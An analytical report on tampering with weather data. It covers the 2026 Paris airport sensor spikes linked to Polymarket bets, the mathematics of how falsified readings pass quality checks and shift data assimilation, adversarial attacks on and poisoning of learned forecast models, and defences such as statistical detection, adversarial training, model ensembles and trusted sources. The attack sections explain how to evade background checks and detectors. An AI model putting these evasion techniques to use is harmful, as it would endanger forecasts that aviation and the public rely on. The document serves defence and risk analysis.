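In April 2026, temperature readings jumped on two evenings at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport, where Météo-France, the national weather service, has a weather station. On 6 April, after an afternoon of about 18 °C, the reading rose suddenly to 22 °C around 7 p.m. and then dropped back (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C and fallen to 16.9 °C when the reading climbed to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Humidity fell sharply at about the same time. Heating air lowers its relative humidity, so a heat source near the instruments could explain both changes.

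Polymarket, an online prediction market, was taking bets on the day's highest temperature at this station. Bets for the two days came to about $1.4 million, more than double the usual amount on each day. One user won $14,000 on 6 April. On 15 April, an anonymous trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets* gives a larger figure for that day, more than $280,000 across three accounts.

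Outsiders noticed the jumps quickly. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both to Météo-France, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance that pays out when a station records certain conditions. Traders who lost money also had a reason to look closely. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the second spike. A limit on plausible temperatures would not have caught it, because the airport's April record is 28.6 °C and its average April maximum is 15.8 °C, according to Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique*.

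Météo-France then inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. The jumps, the bets and the complaint are well established, but it has not been established who tampered with the station, how they did it or whether the winning traders were involved. The hairdryer and the lighter that appear in many news reports come from speculation on internet forums.

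The complaint led the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office to open an investigation on 4 May, according to Unchained's *France orders internet providers to block Polymarket*. The unit gave the case to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime. On 16 July, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), published the next day, still said only that weather sensors "may have been hacked".

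None of these accounts describes a forecast that went wrong because of the readings. The Connexion's *Are French weather forecasts being manipulated as part of a betting scam?* reports a complaint about one station's sensor, although its headline refers to forecasts. It is unclear whether any forecasting system used the readings, because Météo-France's spokesman declined to answer further questions about the data.

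These bets could be won by falsifying a measurement, without changing a forecast. One false reading can raise a day's recorded maximum temperature, and on 15 April the spike raised it by 3.1 °C. A reading that was 5 °C too high for half an hour would raise the day's average by only 0.1 °C. False readings can also do direct harm. Hallali points out that airports use weather readings to choose runways and to decide how far apart aircraft should fly.

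Gamblers have long tampered with weather data, as the historian Jamie Pietruska describes in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. In 1871, the New York Times reported that speculators were blocking the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify temperatures, and some altered the reports while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers.

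Satellite data have similar weak points. Imgrund and colleagues list sabotage by insiders, tampering with transmissions, break-ins at ground stations and security flaws in the satellites themselves. A country could also falsify the data from its own satellites to mislead another.

### How far one reading can move the analysis

Data assimilation limits the effect of a false reading by combining it with the background, the short earlier forecast. Suppose the background temperature at a station is $x_b$, with a typical error of $\sigma_b$, and the station reports $y$, with a typical error of $\sigma_o$. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate combination is

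$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y-x_b),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

For example, if the background is 18 °C and the reading is 22 °C, both with a typical error of 1 °C, then $K$ is one half and the analysis is 20 °C. If the true temperature is 18 °C, the 4 °C error in the reading makes the analysis 2 °C too high.

Weather centres also reject readings that are too far from the background. With honest data, the difference between reading and background has a standard deviation of

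$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}=\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41\ \text{°C}$$

A check set at three standard deviations therefore rejects differences above 4.24 °C. It passes the reading of 22 °C, which differs from the background by 4 °C, and rejects one of 23 °C, which differs by 5 °C. An attacker could shift this analysis away from the background by at most half of 4.24 °C, or about 2.1 °C.

The check compares readings with the background because nobody knows the true temperature. This helps an attacker when the background is wrong. Suppose a cold front has arrived early and the true temperature is 14 °C, while the background is still 18 °C. An accurate reading passes the check and lowers the analysis to 16 °C. If the attacker reports 22 °C instead, the reading is 8 °C too high, but it also passes because it is equally far from the background, and the analysis rises to 20 °C.

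The attacker could also report 18 °C. This false reading matches the background, so a background check can't detect it, and the analysis misses the front completely. If the last forecast missed dangerous weather, an attacker can therefore hide it by sending the forecast's own values back to the weather centre.

### Neighbouring stations and repeated falsification

Nearby stations with unfalsified readings reduce the effect further. Suppose $n$ such stations measure the same temperature as the falsified station, with the same typical error of 1 °C. The analysis is then the plain average of the background and all the readings, so a falsified reading 4 °C too high shifts it by $4/(n+2)$ degrees.

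But an attacker can keep falsifying readings for days. Each background starts from the previous analysis, which the false readings have already shifted, so each new false reading can be further from the truth and still pass the check. The table compares a single falsification with a continuing one in which every false reading is 4 °C above the current background. It assumes that the forecast carries the error forward unchanged and that the weather centre never adjusts its weights.

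| Honest stations nearby | Shift after one analysis | Shift if the falsification continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 °C | Grows by 2 °C with every analysis |
| 1 | 1.33 °C | Approaches 4.00 °C |
| 4 | 0.67 °C | Approaches 1.00 °C |
| 9 | 0.36 °C | Approaches 0.44 °C |

With one honest neighbour, the false station eventually reads 8 °C too high and still passes the check. The honest station, by then 4 °C below the background, is close to failing it. If the attacker falsified the readings slightly more, random errors would often take the honest readings over the limit, and the centre would reject them.

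Imgrund and colleagues expect that a real attacker would have to keep falsifying measurements, because weather services continually replace their forecasts. They suggest that this could help the attacker, who could spread smaller changes over a longer period. The calculation supports their suggestion for places with few instruments, but with nine unfalsified stations nearby, continuing adds less than 0.1 °C. In reality, the wind would also carry the error away from the station, so the error could not keep growing without limit as it does in the first row.

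### Which grid patterns an attacker can reach

A full analysis combines millions of measurements with millions of grid values. The formula has the same form as for one station:

$$x_a=x_b+K\,(y-Hx_b),\qquad K=BH^T\big(HBH^T+R\big)^{-1}$$

Now $x_a$, $x_b$ and $y$ are long lists of numbers. The observation operator $H$ converts grid values into expected measurements. The matrix $B$ holds the expected errors of the background, including how errors at different places and in different variables are correlated. The matrix $R$ holds the expected errors of the measurements.

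If an attacker adds changes $\delta_y$ to the measurements and they all pass quality control, the analysis changes by

$$\delta_x = K\,\delta_y$$

This holds exactly for the formula above and approximately for small changes in a system such as 4D-Var. Each column of $K$ is the pattern one measurement produces on the grid. Someone who controls a thousand measurements can therefore produce only combinations of those thousand patterns, while the attacks in the published experiments could change millions of grid values separately.

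Suppose two neighbouring towns, A and B, have background errors of 1 °C with a correlation of 0.8. If only A has a station, also with an error of 1 °C, raising the station's reading by 4 °C raises the analysis by 2.0 °C in A and 1.6 °C in B. A false reading from this station cannot make the analysis warmer in A and colder in B.

If the attacker controls stations in both towns, raising both readings by 4 °C raises the analysis by about 2.6 °C in each town. Raising one reading and lowering the other by 4 °C changes the analysis by only about 0.7 °C in each. Assimilation weakens opposite changes in neighbouring towns because the background's errors there are usually similar. It would weaken FABLE's fine-grained changes for the same reason.

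A false satellite radiance changes the estimated temperatures throughout a deep layer of air. Through $B$, it can also change variables that the satellite doesn't measure, such as wind, but the weather centre's estimates in $B$ determine how the wind changes.

To find the most effective false measurements, an attacker needs the combined response of the assimilation and the forecast. If $K$ is the assimilation's response to small changes in the measurements, $A$ is the forecast model's response to small changes in the grid, and $g$ is the attacker's aim, then the best direction for measurements with equal limits is $K^TA^Tg$. The attacker can compute $A^Tg$ from a model's published weights, but not $K$, which depends on the centre's error estimates and on which other instruments report at the same time. The attacker would have to estimate $K$ or obtain it from someone inside the centre.

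### Does the GenCast budget match control of one satellite?

Imgrund and colleagues argue that someone who controls a single polar-orbiting satellite could raise the noise in GenCast's input by 0.25%, the largest increase they allow in their attacks. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's assimilation, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Because observation errors are usually larger than background errors, the researchers use the background error as a cautious substitute and then set the limit well below 1%.

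The figure of 100 satellites is probably too high for any one day. Its source is ECMWF's documentation of ERA5, which covers decades, so the figure may include satellites that never worked at the same time. Imgrund and colleagues' counts for American, European and Chinese operators add up to 66. ECMWF says it uses around 90 satellite instruments, and one satellite often carries several. But with fewer satellites, each would have more influence, so a figure that is too high understates the influence of each one.

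An average share of 1% is also reasonable. On the Met Office's figures, satellites account for about 80% of the total impact on forecasts, an average of 0.8% for each of 100 satellites. But shares vary widely. A satellite that carries several important sounders would give an attacker far more influence than one that carries a single minor instrument. A satellite also has most influence where it has just passed and few others have, so its share over the Southern Ocean could be very different from its share over Europe.

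The step from a 1% share to a 0.25% increase in noise is harder to check, because Imgrund and colleagues do not derive one number from the other. A simple model shows how much the satellite would have to falsify its readings to achieve the changes that this budget most likely allows, about 7% of the background error. Suppose $N$ satellites measure the same quantity with equal, independent errors. The weight of one satellite in the analysis is then

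$$w=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_o^2+N\sigma_b^2}$$

With 100 satellites and $\sigma_o=\sigma_b$, $w$ is 1/101, or about 1%. To shift the analysis by 7% of the background error, the attacker must shift the satellite's readings by about $0.07/w$ background errors. The table compares this with the largest shift that would pass a check at three standard deviations if the unfalsified reading matched the background. All shifts are in units of the background error. The third column uses the smaller changes, about 3% of the background error, that were more than enough to produce false extreme rain in the GenCast experiments.

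| Satellite error relative to background error | Largest shift that passes | Shift needed for false extreme rain | Shift needed for the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

With 100 equal satellites, the full budget is thus too large for one of them unless its errors are about three times the background's. Even then, some readings would fail, because 7.7 is a typical value and some places need larger changes. But false extreme rain requires changes only about half as large, which would mostly pass. With 50 satellites, the full budget would require shifts of only about 4 background errors, which would typically pass in all three cases. An attacker could therefore plausibly make changes of the required size through one satellite, but may not be able to cause the largest forecast errors in the experiments.

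The assumption that an attacker can shape every variable is much harder to justify. The search could separately alter each of the roughly 10 million values in GenCast's two input states. If the 60 million observations available to ECMWF's system each day all came from 100 satellites, each satellite would supply 600,000 on average. An attacker who falsified all the observations from an average satellite could then control at most 6% of the independent patterns in the two states.

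If the attack's pattern were unrelated to the patterns that the satellite can produce, the attacker could achieve only about a quarter of the original effect, because $\sqrt{0.06}\approx 0.24$. That would be like shrinking the changes from 7% to less than 2% of the background error, which is smaller than the changes needed to produce false extreme weather. The true effect could be much larger, because satellites mostly produce broad patterns and learned models often respond more strongly to these than to fine detail. It could also be smaller, because many of a satellite's measurements overlap.

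Imgrund and colleagues reply to such doubts that their budget is conservative and "clearly underestimates" what control of a satellite would allow. For example, they require the changes to average zero, although a real attacker might also shift the average. They add that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over each grid point about twice a day, so one satellite can affect the whole globe. These are good arguments about the size and coverage of the changes, but they don't show that falsified radiances from a satellite can produce the particular combination of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure changes that the search found.

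Timing is another difficulty. The attack's algorithm computes its changes from the actual starting states, but a real attacker must falsify the measurements before those states have been calculated. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using a forecast of the starting states instead. That forecast would differ from the actual states by about the normal background error, some 14 times the size of the changes, so the attack could be weaker.

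The most direct test would be to falsify one satellite's radiances, repeat the assimilation with all the other measurements intact and run GenCast from the result. The search would have to include an estimate of $K$, so that it was limited to changes the satellite could cause. If the forecasts still showed false storms, this would be strong evidence for the single-satellite claim.

### Attacks through observation-driven models

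Observation-driven models such as GraphDOP make part of the attacker's work easier because a single neural network turns the measurements into a forecast. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient for every reading without estimating $K$ or working out which false readings would produce a desired grid. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to allow the same kind of attack directly on measurements. Combining HealDA with a learned forecast model creates a similar opportunity, because both are neural networks.

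Let $J$ be the attacker's aim, such as the forecast wind speed at a city, and let $c$ be the largest change that the attacker dares to make to any reading. For small changes, the best choice is to shift each controlled reading by $c$ in whichever direction increases $J$. The total effect is

$$\Delta J\approx c\sum_{i\in S}\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i}\right|$$

where $S$ is the set of readings that the attacker controls.

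This sum can be large even if $S$ is a small part of the data. Suppose all of HealDA's roughly ten million input numbers influence the target equally and have independent random errors of typical size $c$. These errors mostly cancel, so their combined effect is about $\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}$, or 3,200, times that of a single error. An attacker who controls 1% of the readings can make 100,000 changes of size $c$ that all shift the target in the same direction, which has about 32 times the combined effect of the random errors.

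In practice, some readings influence a forecast far more than others, as GraphDOP's forecast of the storm over Ireland showed. A hijacked satellite is of little use to an attacker unless it passes over the right area in time. But the attacker could also use the calculation that Laloyaux and colleagues used to find the most influential readings to identify that area.

Seo and colleagues came close to an attack when they shifted artificial temperature readings over the Tibetan Plateau, but they used simple uniform shifts and did not search for the most harmful ones. An attack on an observation-driven model would use gradients to choose the shifts and then feed the altered readings into the model.

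Such models can also lack some of the protection of conventional assimilation. HealDA has no background to compare measurements with. It also averages satellite readings in groups that each come from a single satellite, so someone who controls that satellite controls the whole average. In WeatherNext 3, false satellite images would bypass assimilation too.

A weather service could still check measurements against its previous forecast before giving them to an observation-driven model. The attacker would also be more restricted than in the GenCast experiments, because they could change only the readings from instruments they control. A realistic attack on such a model is easier to compute than one on GenCast, but it may well be weaker than the published attacks on complete grids.

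### Falsified training data

An attacker could instead falsify the data used to train a model. This can affect every forecast until the developers retrain the model, whereas a false reading in the live input affects the current forecast and, through the background, some later ones.

According to a summary by Deng and colleagues, Chichifoi and colleagues tested how falsified data affects temperature forecasts made with federated learning. In this method, several organisations, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data. They send the resulting weights, or the changes to them, to a central server, which combines them into one model. The researchers found that corrupting the data of a small number of clients could distort forecasts over large regions.

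Federated learning is vulnerable because the server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check them. If it averages the updates from 100 clients, a false update of normal size has a weight of 1%. But a client that sends one 100 times as large can have as much influence as all the others together, unless the server limits the size of updates.

Most leading global models learn from ERA5, in which ECMWF has already combined the measurements with a background forecast. One false day in 40 years of this data is less than 0.01% of the archive. The danger is greater when developers adjust a model to recent data. One false day is about 0.5% of a six-month set, and falsified readings from a satellite throughout that period would affect the whole set. Observation-driven models learn directly from archived measurements, so their developers need to know which of those measurements later turned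 out to be false.

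## Detecting altered data and limiting the damage

Weather centres can try to catch falsified data before a forecast model uses them, or build forecasting systems that do less harm when false data get through. The evidence for most of these defences comes from other kinds of forecasting or from experiments with a different purpose.

### A test for extra noise

Imgrund and colleagues examined whether a weather centre could detect their attack on GenCast by the noise it adds to the analysis. They treat the natural errors, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the attacker's changes as independent noise with a bell-curve distribution, so any attack raises the total variance. A chi-square test for variance computes

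$$\frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

from $n$ values with measured variance $s^2$, and raises an alarm if the result is higher than clean data would almost ever produce.

The test favours the defender, because Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the natural variance never changes and that the weather centre knows it exactly. For each attack, they estimated the least noise needed to produce a false extreme forecast and then calculated the chance of an alarm. They used two older methods, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, for comparison.

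| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| GenCast attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The older attacks are easier to detect only because they need more noise to produce an extreme forecast. They often need more than the largest amount tested, so Imgrund and colleagues estimated the required noise by extrapolation.

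The paper doesn't report how many values the test uses or what its false-alarm rate is. The false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.2%, because the test flagged only 0.20% of the rain attacks, and a test for raised variance flags altered data at least as often as clean data.

### Why the number of values matters

Faking extreme wind or heat required raising the total noise level by about 0.08% on average. Variance is the square of the noise level, so it rises by about 0.16%. Even without an attack, a variance measured from $n$ independent values typically varies by a fraction $\sqrt{2/n}$ by chance. For one variable on GenCast's grid of 65,160 points, that is 0.55%, more than three times the attack's effect.

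A larger sample makes the rise easier to see. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms every two years with four analyses a day.

| Values in the test | Sampling error of the variance | Chance of detecting a 0.16% rise |
|---|---|---|
| One variable (65,160) | 0.55% | 0.3% |
| One full state (5 million) | 0.063% | 29% |
| Both starting states (10 million) | 0.045% | 69% |
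| One full state, errors shared in groups of 100 | 0.63% | 0.2% |

If all the errors were independent, a test on both starting states would catch most attacks of this size. The reported 3% probably reflects a smaller sample or a stricter alarm threshold, so a defender could do better under these assumptions.

The last row is closer to reality because neighbouring errors are correlated. With correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between the errors, the effective number of independent values is

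$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

If every group of 100 values shares the same error, 5 million values contain only 50,000 independent errors. Groups of this size are plausible because an error pattern 500 kilometres across covers about 20 points of a 1-degree grid near the equator and usually extends over several heights.

A real weather centre would also have to know the natural variance far more precisely than is possible. If that variance were 5% higher on stormy days than on calm ones, the difference would be about 30 times the attack's effect. The centre can't measure the errors directly either, because it doesn't know the true state of the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues are therefore right that this test would not work in practice.

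### What the percentage means

The calculation above treats the percentages as increases in total noise, as the paper's charts do. If they instead measured the size of the changes themselves, the attack would be far harder to detect, because small independent errors add very little to the total variance.

| | If 0.08% is the rise in total noise | If 0.08% is the size of the changes |
|---|---|---|
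| Changes relative to background error | 4% | 0.08% |
| Rise in variance | 0.16% | 0.000064% |
| Independent values needed for a rise of three sampling errors | 7 million | 44 trillion |

The detection results are further evidence that the percentages refer to total noise. DP-Attacker used, on average, less than the maximum of 0.25% to produce extreme temperatures, and the test detected it 46% of the time. If 0.25% were the size of the changes, variance would rise by only about 0.0006%, too little for any test on 10 million values to detect. Nearly half of the runs would have had to exceed the maximum many times over to produce that detection rate.

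### Looking for patterns

The variance test does not take into account where the changes are. Suppose the natural errors at two neighbouring grid points have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.4. If an attacker raises one value and lowers the other by a typical 0.04, the variance at each point rises by 0.16%, but the variance of the difference rises by 1.6%. With 32,580 separate pairs of points and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test on the differences would detect this change about 39% of the time, compared with about 2% for a test on the single values.

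Such a test would miss a smooth change that shifts both neighbours together, and falsified measurements mostly produce this kind of change after data assimilation.

Deng and colleagues provide some evidence that changes in spatial and temporal patterns can reveal an attack. Before developing their own attack, FABLE, they applied three existing ones to North American temperatures. TAAOWPF and STPGD altered both the spatial and the temporal correlations of the input, while ALA mainly altered the spatial ones. They designed FABLE to avoid these changes, but of the five settings they tested, the one that left the most natural-looking input also missed the target forecast by more. These results are average differences between clean and altered data, so they do not establish how often a detector would catch a single altered input or raise a false alarm.

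Another check is to test whether wind and pressure are in balance, because the GenCast attack does not require its changes to preserve that balance. Imgrund and colleagues suggest in the October 2025 conference version of their paper, though not in the April version, that physical inconsistencies might reveal an attack. They warn that measurement errors also upset the balance, and that a detector of unusual weather may flag real extremes. An attacker who knows about a balance check can also add balance as a constraint when searching for changes to the data.

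Mahendran and colleagues, in their February 2026 white paper for ECMWF, suggest monitoring the input with tests for changes in its distribution, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Widening a bell curve by 0.08% creates a gap of about 0.0002. The test can detect gaps of about 0.005 with 65,160 independent values and about 0.0006 with 5 million, so it is even less sensitive to this attack than the variance test. It could still detect cruder attacks, such as the one by Arif and colleagues, which probably altered temperatures by more than 10 °C.

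### Checking the measurements themselves

The most important omission is the satellite that the attacker is assumed to control, whose readings must change far more than the analysis does. In the example with 100 satellites whose errors are as large as the background's, those readings had to shift by about 3.2 times the background error to produce a false forecast of extreme rain.

In this example, the difference between a reading and the background has a variance of 2 without falsification, in units of the background error squared. The falsification adds about 10, so the variance rises sixfold. If the satellite's errors are three times the background's, the variance still more than doubles. About 100 independent readings would be enough to detect either increase, even if every reading passed its individual check.

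An attacker who controls ten of the 100 satellites could shift each reading by only about 0.32 times the background error, which would raise the variance by about 5%. If each satellite supplies 6,000 effectively independent readings a day, the daily sampling error is 1.8%, so the rise would be clear after a few days, provided the normal variance is steady. The centre therefore has more chances to notice an attacker who has to keep falsifying readings until people act on the forecast.

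These figures come from a simple model, and a real attacker could concentrate the changes where the satellite has the most influence. But they show that failing to detect an attack in the analysis is weak evidence that it is undetectable in the measurements. The GenCast results support the conclusion that the total variance of the analysis does not reveal the attack, but not the broader conclusion that statistical detection is not viable.

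### Adversarial training

A developer can also train the model on attacks. For each training example, a search finds the most harmful change within the budget, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the resulting error:

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname{mean}_x\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} R\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,z\big)$$

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues tested adversarial training on two wind power forecasting models in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023). Without it, the model that forecasts the output of individual wind farms withstood even powerful attacks, while the model that uses weather maps to forecast the output of a whole region was very vulnerable. Adversarial training made the regional model much more robust and hardly changed the robustness of the other. Both became slightly less accurate on unaltered data.

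This is encouraging for services that turn weather forecasts into power forecasts, where a small change in the wind map should change power output only slightly. It is weaker evidence about global weather models, because a small change in the atmosphere can lead to a different storm. Training pairs the altered state with the target $z$, which is the weather that followed the original state. If the atmosphere had really been in the altered state, different weather might have followed, so the training can teach the model to ignore differences that matter.

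In a white paper, Mahendran and colleagues at the technology company Eviden recommend training on altered inputs only where a model responds strongly to a change that should have little effect. To find such cases, developers would need to know how the real atmosphere would respond, for example by running a physics-based forecast from the same altered state. The paper discusses possible defences but does not test them.

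The computation required is a further obstacle to adversarial training. A two-day GenCast attack updates its changes 50 times, with 8 passes through the network per update, or 400 passes in total. Ordinary training uses one pass per example. A search with a single update over one 12-hour step would need only two passes, but it would find weaker attacks, and a model trained on weak attacks may still fail against strong ones. Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to require too much computation or to make forecasts worse. They recommend that developers at least test new models against attacks like theirs.

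### Smoothing and filtering

Smoothing the input removes fine patterns, whether they are false or real. A Gaussian filter with standard deviation $s$ multiplies the amplitude of a wave of length $\lambda$ by $e^{-2\pi^2s^2/\lambda^2}$. The table uses $s = 100$ kilometres.

| Wavelength | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| 200 km | 1% |
| 500 km | 45% |
| 1,000 km | 82% |
| 2,000 km | 95% |

Filtering out fine-scale patterns would remove much of an attack whose changes alternate between neighbouring points, as FABLE's do on a fine grid. It would also blur the core of a tropical cyclone. An attacker who knows about the filter can use broader patterns instead. The perturbation that diverted Typhoon Chanthu in FuXi and WRF contained no patterns smaller than about 200 kilometres. It was larger than the changes in the GenCast attack, but its success suggests that filtering alone is unlikely to be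 enough.

Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is too weak against changes spread over the whole globe. Yoon and colleagues did not test the method on weather data.

### Comparison with physics-based forecasts

A weather centre could check a learned forecast against numerical weather prediction (NWP) whenever the learned model predicts an extreme event. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate for two reasons. If an attacker hides a storm, the learned model predicts nothing extreme and nobody runs the check. If the two forecasts disagree, the learned one may be right, since learned models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately than NWP.

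The objection about hidden storms applies only if the centre runs physics-based forecasts selectively. ECMWF runs them every day anyway, so it can compare them with the learned forecasts in all weather. This comparison would become harder if weather services retired their physics-based models to save computing power.

Disagreement between the two forecasts is poor proof of an attack. If they disagree about a possible extreme event in some region on 20 days a year without an attack, and an attack occurs once in ten years, only about one disagreement in 200 would be due to an attack. But forecasters don't need proof to check the measurements more closely or issue a more cautious forecast.

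A more serious weakness is that both forecasts usually start from the same analysis, so an attack that exploits a real atmospheric instability will make both wrong. Mahendran and colleagues are probably too optimistic in arguing that designing an attack for a physics-based model would take too much time and computing to be feasible. ECMWF has computed fast-growing perturbations for its physics-based ensemble since the 1990s, and an attacker could also design the changes on a learned model, as Pu and colleagues did before testing them in WRF. No one has tested whether comparing the forecasts would expose the GenCast attack.

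### Several learned models

Running several learned models takes fewer resources. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be unable to mislead all the models with the same change while staying within the limits of natural noise, and that a wide spread between the forecasts could serve as a warning.

How much this helps depends on how similar the models are. Suppose $m$ models are equally sensitive and respond almost linearly, and the most harmful patterns for any two of them have a cosine similarity of $c$. A single change designed to mislead all of them equally achieves a share

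$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,c}{m}}$$

of the effect that a change of the same size could have on one model alone.

| Number of models | Unrelated sensitivities ($c=0$) | Partly shared ($c=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 87% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% |

If the models share some sensitivities, using even ten of them would force an attacker to make the changes only about 35% larger. The GenCast experiments allowed changes nearly twice as large as those needed to produce false forecasts of extreme wind or heat, so an attacker might have room for that increase. About half the effect of Ueyama and colleagues' attack on GenCast carried over to GraphCast, although nobody had designed the changes to mislead both models. Models with different training data and designs would give better protection than several trained on ERA5.

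An attacker needs the weights of every model to calculate the change that works best against all of them together. A weather centre could therefore keep one checking model private. Secrecy conflicts with the openness meteorologists value, which also lets outside researchers find errors. Mahendran and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and note that even with a published model, an attacker would usually still have to break into a data source.

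### Trusted sources

Keeping false measurements out protects every kind of forecast model. Mahendran and colleagues report that ECMWF divides its network into security zones with several layers of protection. They also list controlled access and encrypted processing of satellite data among the necessary measures. These measures make it harder to alter data in transit or at the centre, but they can't stop a satellite's operator from supplying false readings, because those arrive through the proper channel.

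For military and space operations, Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only trusted and carefully validated sources. How much accuracy this restriction loses depends on whom a country trusts. They count 49 American, 14 European and 3 Chinese weather satellites. A European service that trusted only European satellites would lose 79% of these, while one that also trusted American satellites would lose 5%. Satellites differ greatly in value, so a centre would have to run data-denial experiments to find out how either choice would affect its forecasts.

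Imgrund and colleagues argue for delaying the large-scale use of learned models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Weather services already use such models, and no service can fully trust every source. The experiments support keeping physics-based forecasts and independent measurements more than they support withdrawing learned models.

A less drastic option is to leave out one source at a time. A learned assimilation system such as HealDA produces an analysis in under a second, so a centre could repeat the analysis without each satellite in turn and run a forecast from each result. If a predicted hurricane disappears only when one satellite is left out, staff should examine that satellite's data. The disappearance wouldn't prove falsification, because a satellite with unaltered data may be the only one that observed the storm. This method would also miss an attack spread over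 several satellites.

Laloyaux and colleagues showed with GraphDOP that gradients offer a quicker way to find the measurements a forecast depends on. Mahendran and colleagues caution that small input changes can alter such explanations even when the forecast stays the same, and that an attacker can manipulate them.

### Station security and human review

People rather than an automatic check noticed the temperature jumps at Charles de Gaulle airport. In *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues use the case to argue for continuous monitoring of weather stations. Jesper Dramsch works on AIFS at ECMWF. The group considers tampering with a single station relatively easy to catch and worries more about someone remotely shifting the readings of many stations by amounts that look plausible at each one.

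A small falsification coordinated across many stations can be hard to detect, even from their average. Suppose an attacker raises the readings of 100 neighbouring stations by 0.3 °C. Suppose also that each station and the background have a typical error of 1 °C, and that the background's errors at any two stations have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging over the stations removes most of their own random errors but not the background error they share. The average difference from the background therefore still varies by about 0.9 °C, three times the falsification.

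If the attacker controls only half of the stations, comparing the two halves works better because the shared background error cancels out. The typical random difference between the halves is then about 0.22 °C, so a shift of 0.3 °C would not stand out in one comparison but would after ten independent ones. The centre has to know which stations to group together, so it should compare them by owner, data supplier and software as well as by location.

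Kuglitsch and colleagues point out that careful checks of measurements and station records can take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. They want faster versions of the methods climate scientists use to correct old records. They also want station operators, weather services and forecasting centres to pass warnings about suspicious data to one another and to the people who act on the forecast. The article is an opinion piece and does not test these measures, but the Paris case illustrates the need to share warnings, because the people who spotted the jumps did not run the station.

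Human review of the finished forecast is less reliable. A meteorologist would probably question the implausibly cold forecast that the attack produced for the 2006 heatwave, but would have little reason to suspect the false track for Hurricane Katrina. Reviewers would be more likely to notice altered data if they could also see the physics-based forecast and any unusual differences between instruments.

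Mahendran and colleagues recommend voluntary codes of conduct that cover human oversight and cybersecurity. They also recommend red-teaming, in which staff or contractors play the attacker and look for weaknesses. Such an exercise could follow a falsified reading all the way to a published warning and test whether anyone notices the error in time to withdraw the warning. ECMWF plans to use feedback from a seminar on the white papers to revise both the papers and its guidance for developers. That work will also contribute to the ethics group of EUMETNET-AI, a project of European weather services.

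## What an adversarial test shows about operational reliability

In the GenCast experiments, researchers changed the model's input directly and measured its output. An attack could make a real warning go wrong in the same way only if it worked on the models that weather centres run every day and the false forecast convinced the people who use those models.

### How weather centres use learned models

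The large centres run learned models alongside physics-based ones, but they combine the two in different ways.

| Centre | Learned system | New forecasts | Relation to the physics-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS, single and ensemble | Every 6 hours | Separate forecasts from the same analysis |
| NOAA (United States) | AIGFS and AIGEFS | Every 6 hours (AIGEFS) | A third system pools both ensembles |
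| Deutscher Wetterdienst (Germany) | AICON | Every 3 hours | AICON supplements the ICON model |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | GEML | Not stated | GEML guides the physics-based model |

According to ECMWF, both versions of AIFS forecast 15 days ahead and start from the centre's operational analysis. The centre upgraded them on 12 May 2026 together with its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that it wants to combine the two approaches rather than replace physics-based modelling.

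NOAA, the American agency that includes the National Weather Service, pools 31 forecasts from its learned ensemble with 31 from its physics-based one. The combination consistently beats either ensemble alone, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, started its AI-based model AICON on 2 March 2026, after training it on 15 years of the service's own analyses (*Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026).

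The Canadian system combines the two methods most closely. While the physics-based model runs, software nudges its large-scale weather patterns towards GEML's forecast and lets smaller patterns develop freely (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026).

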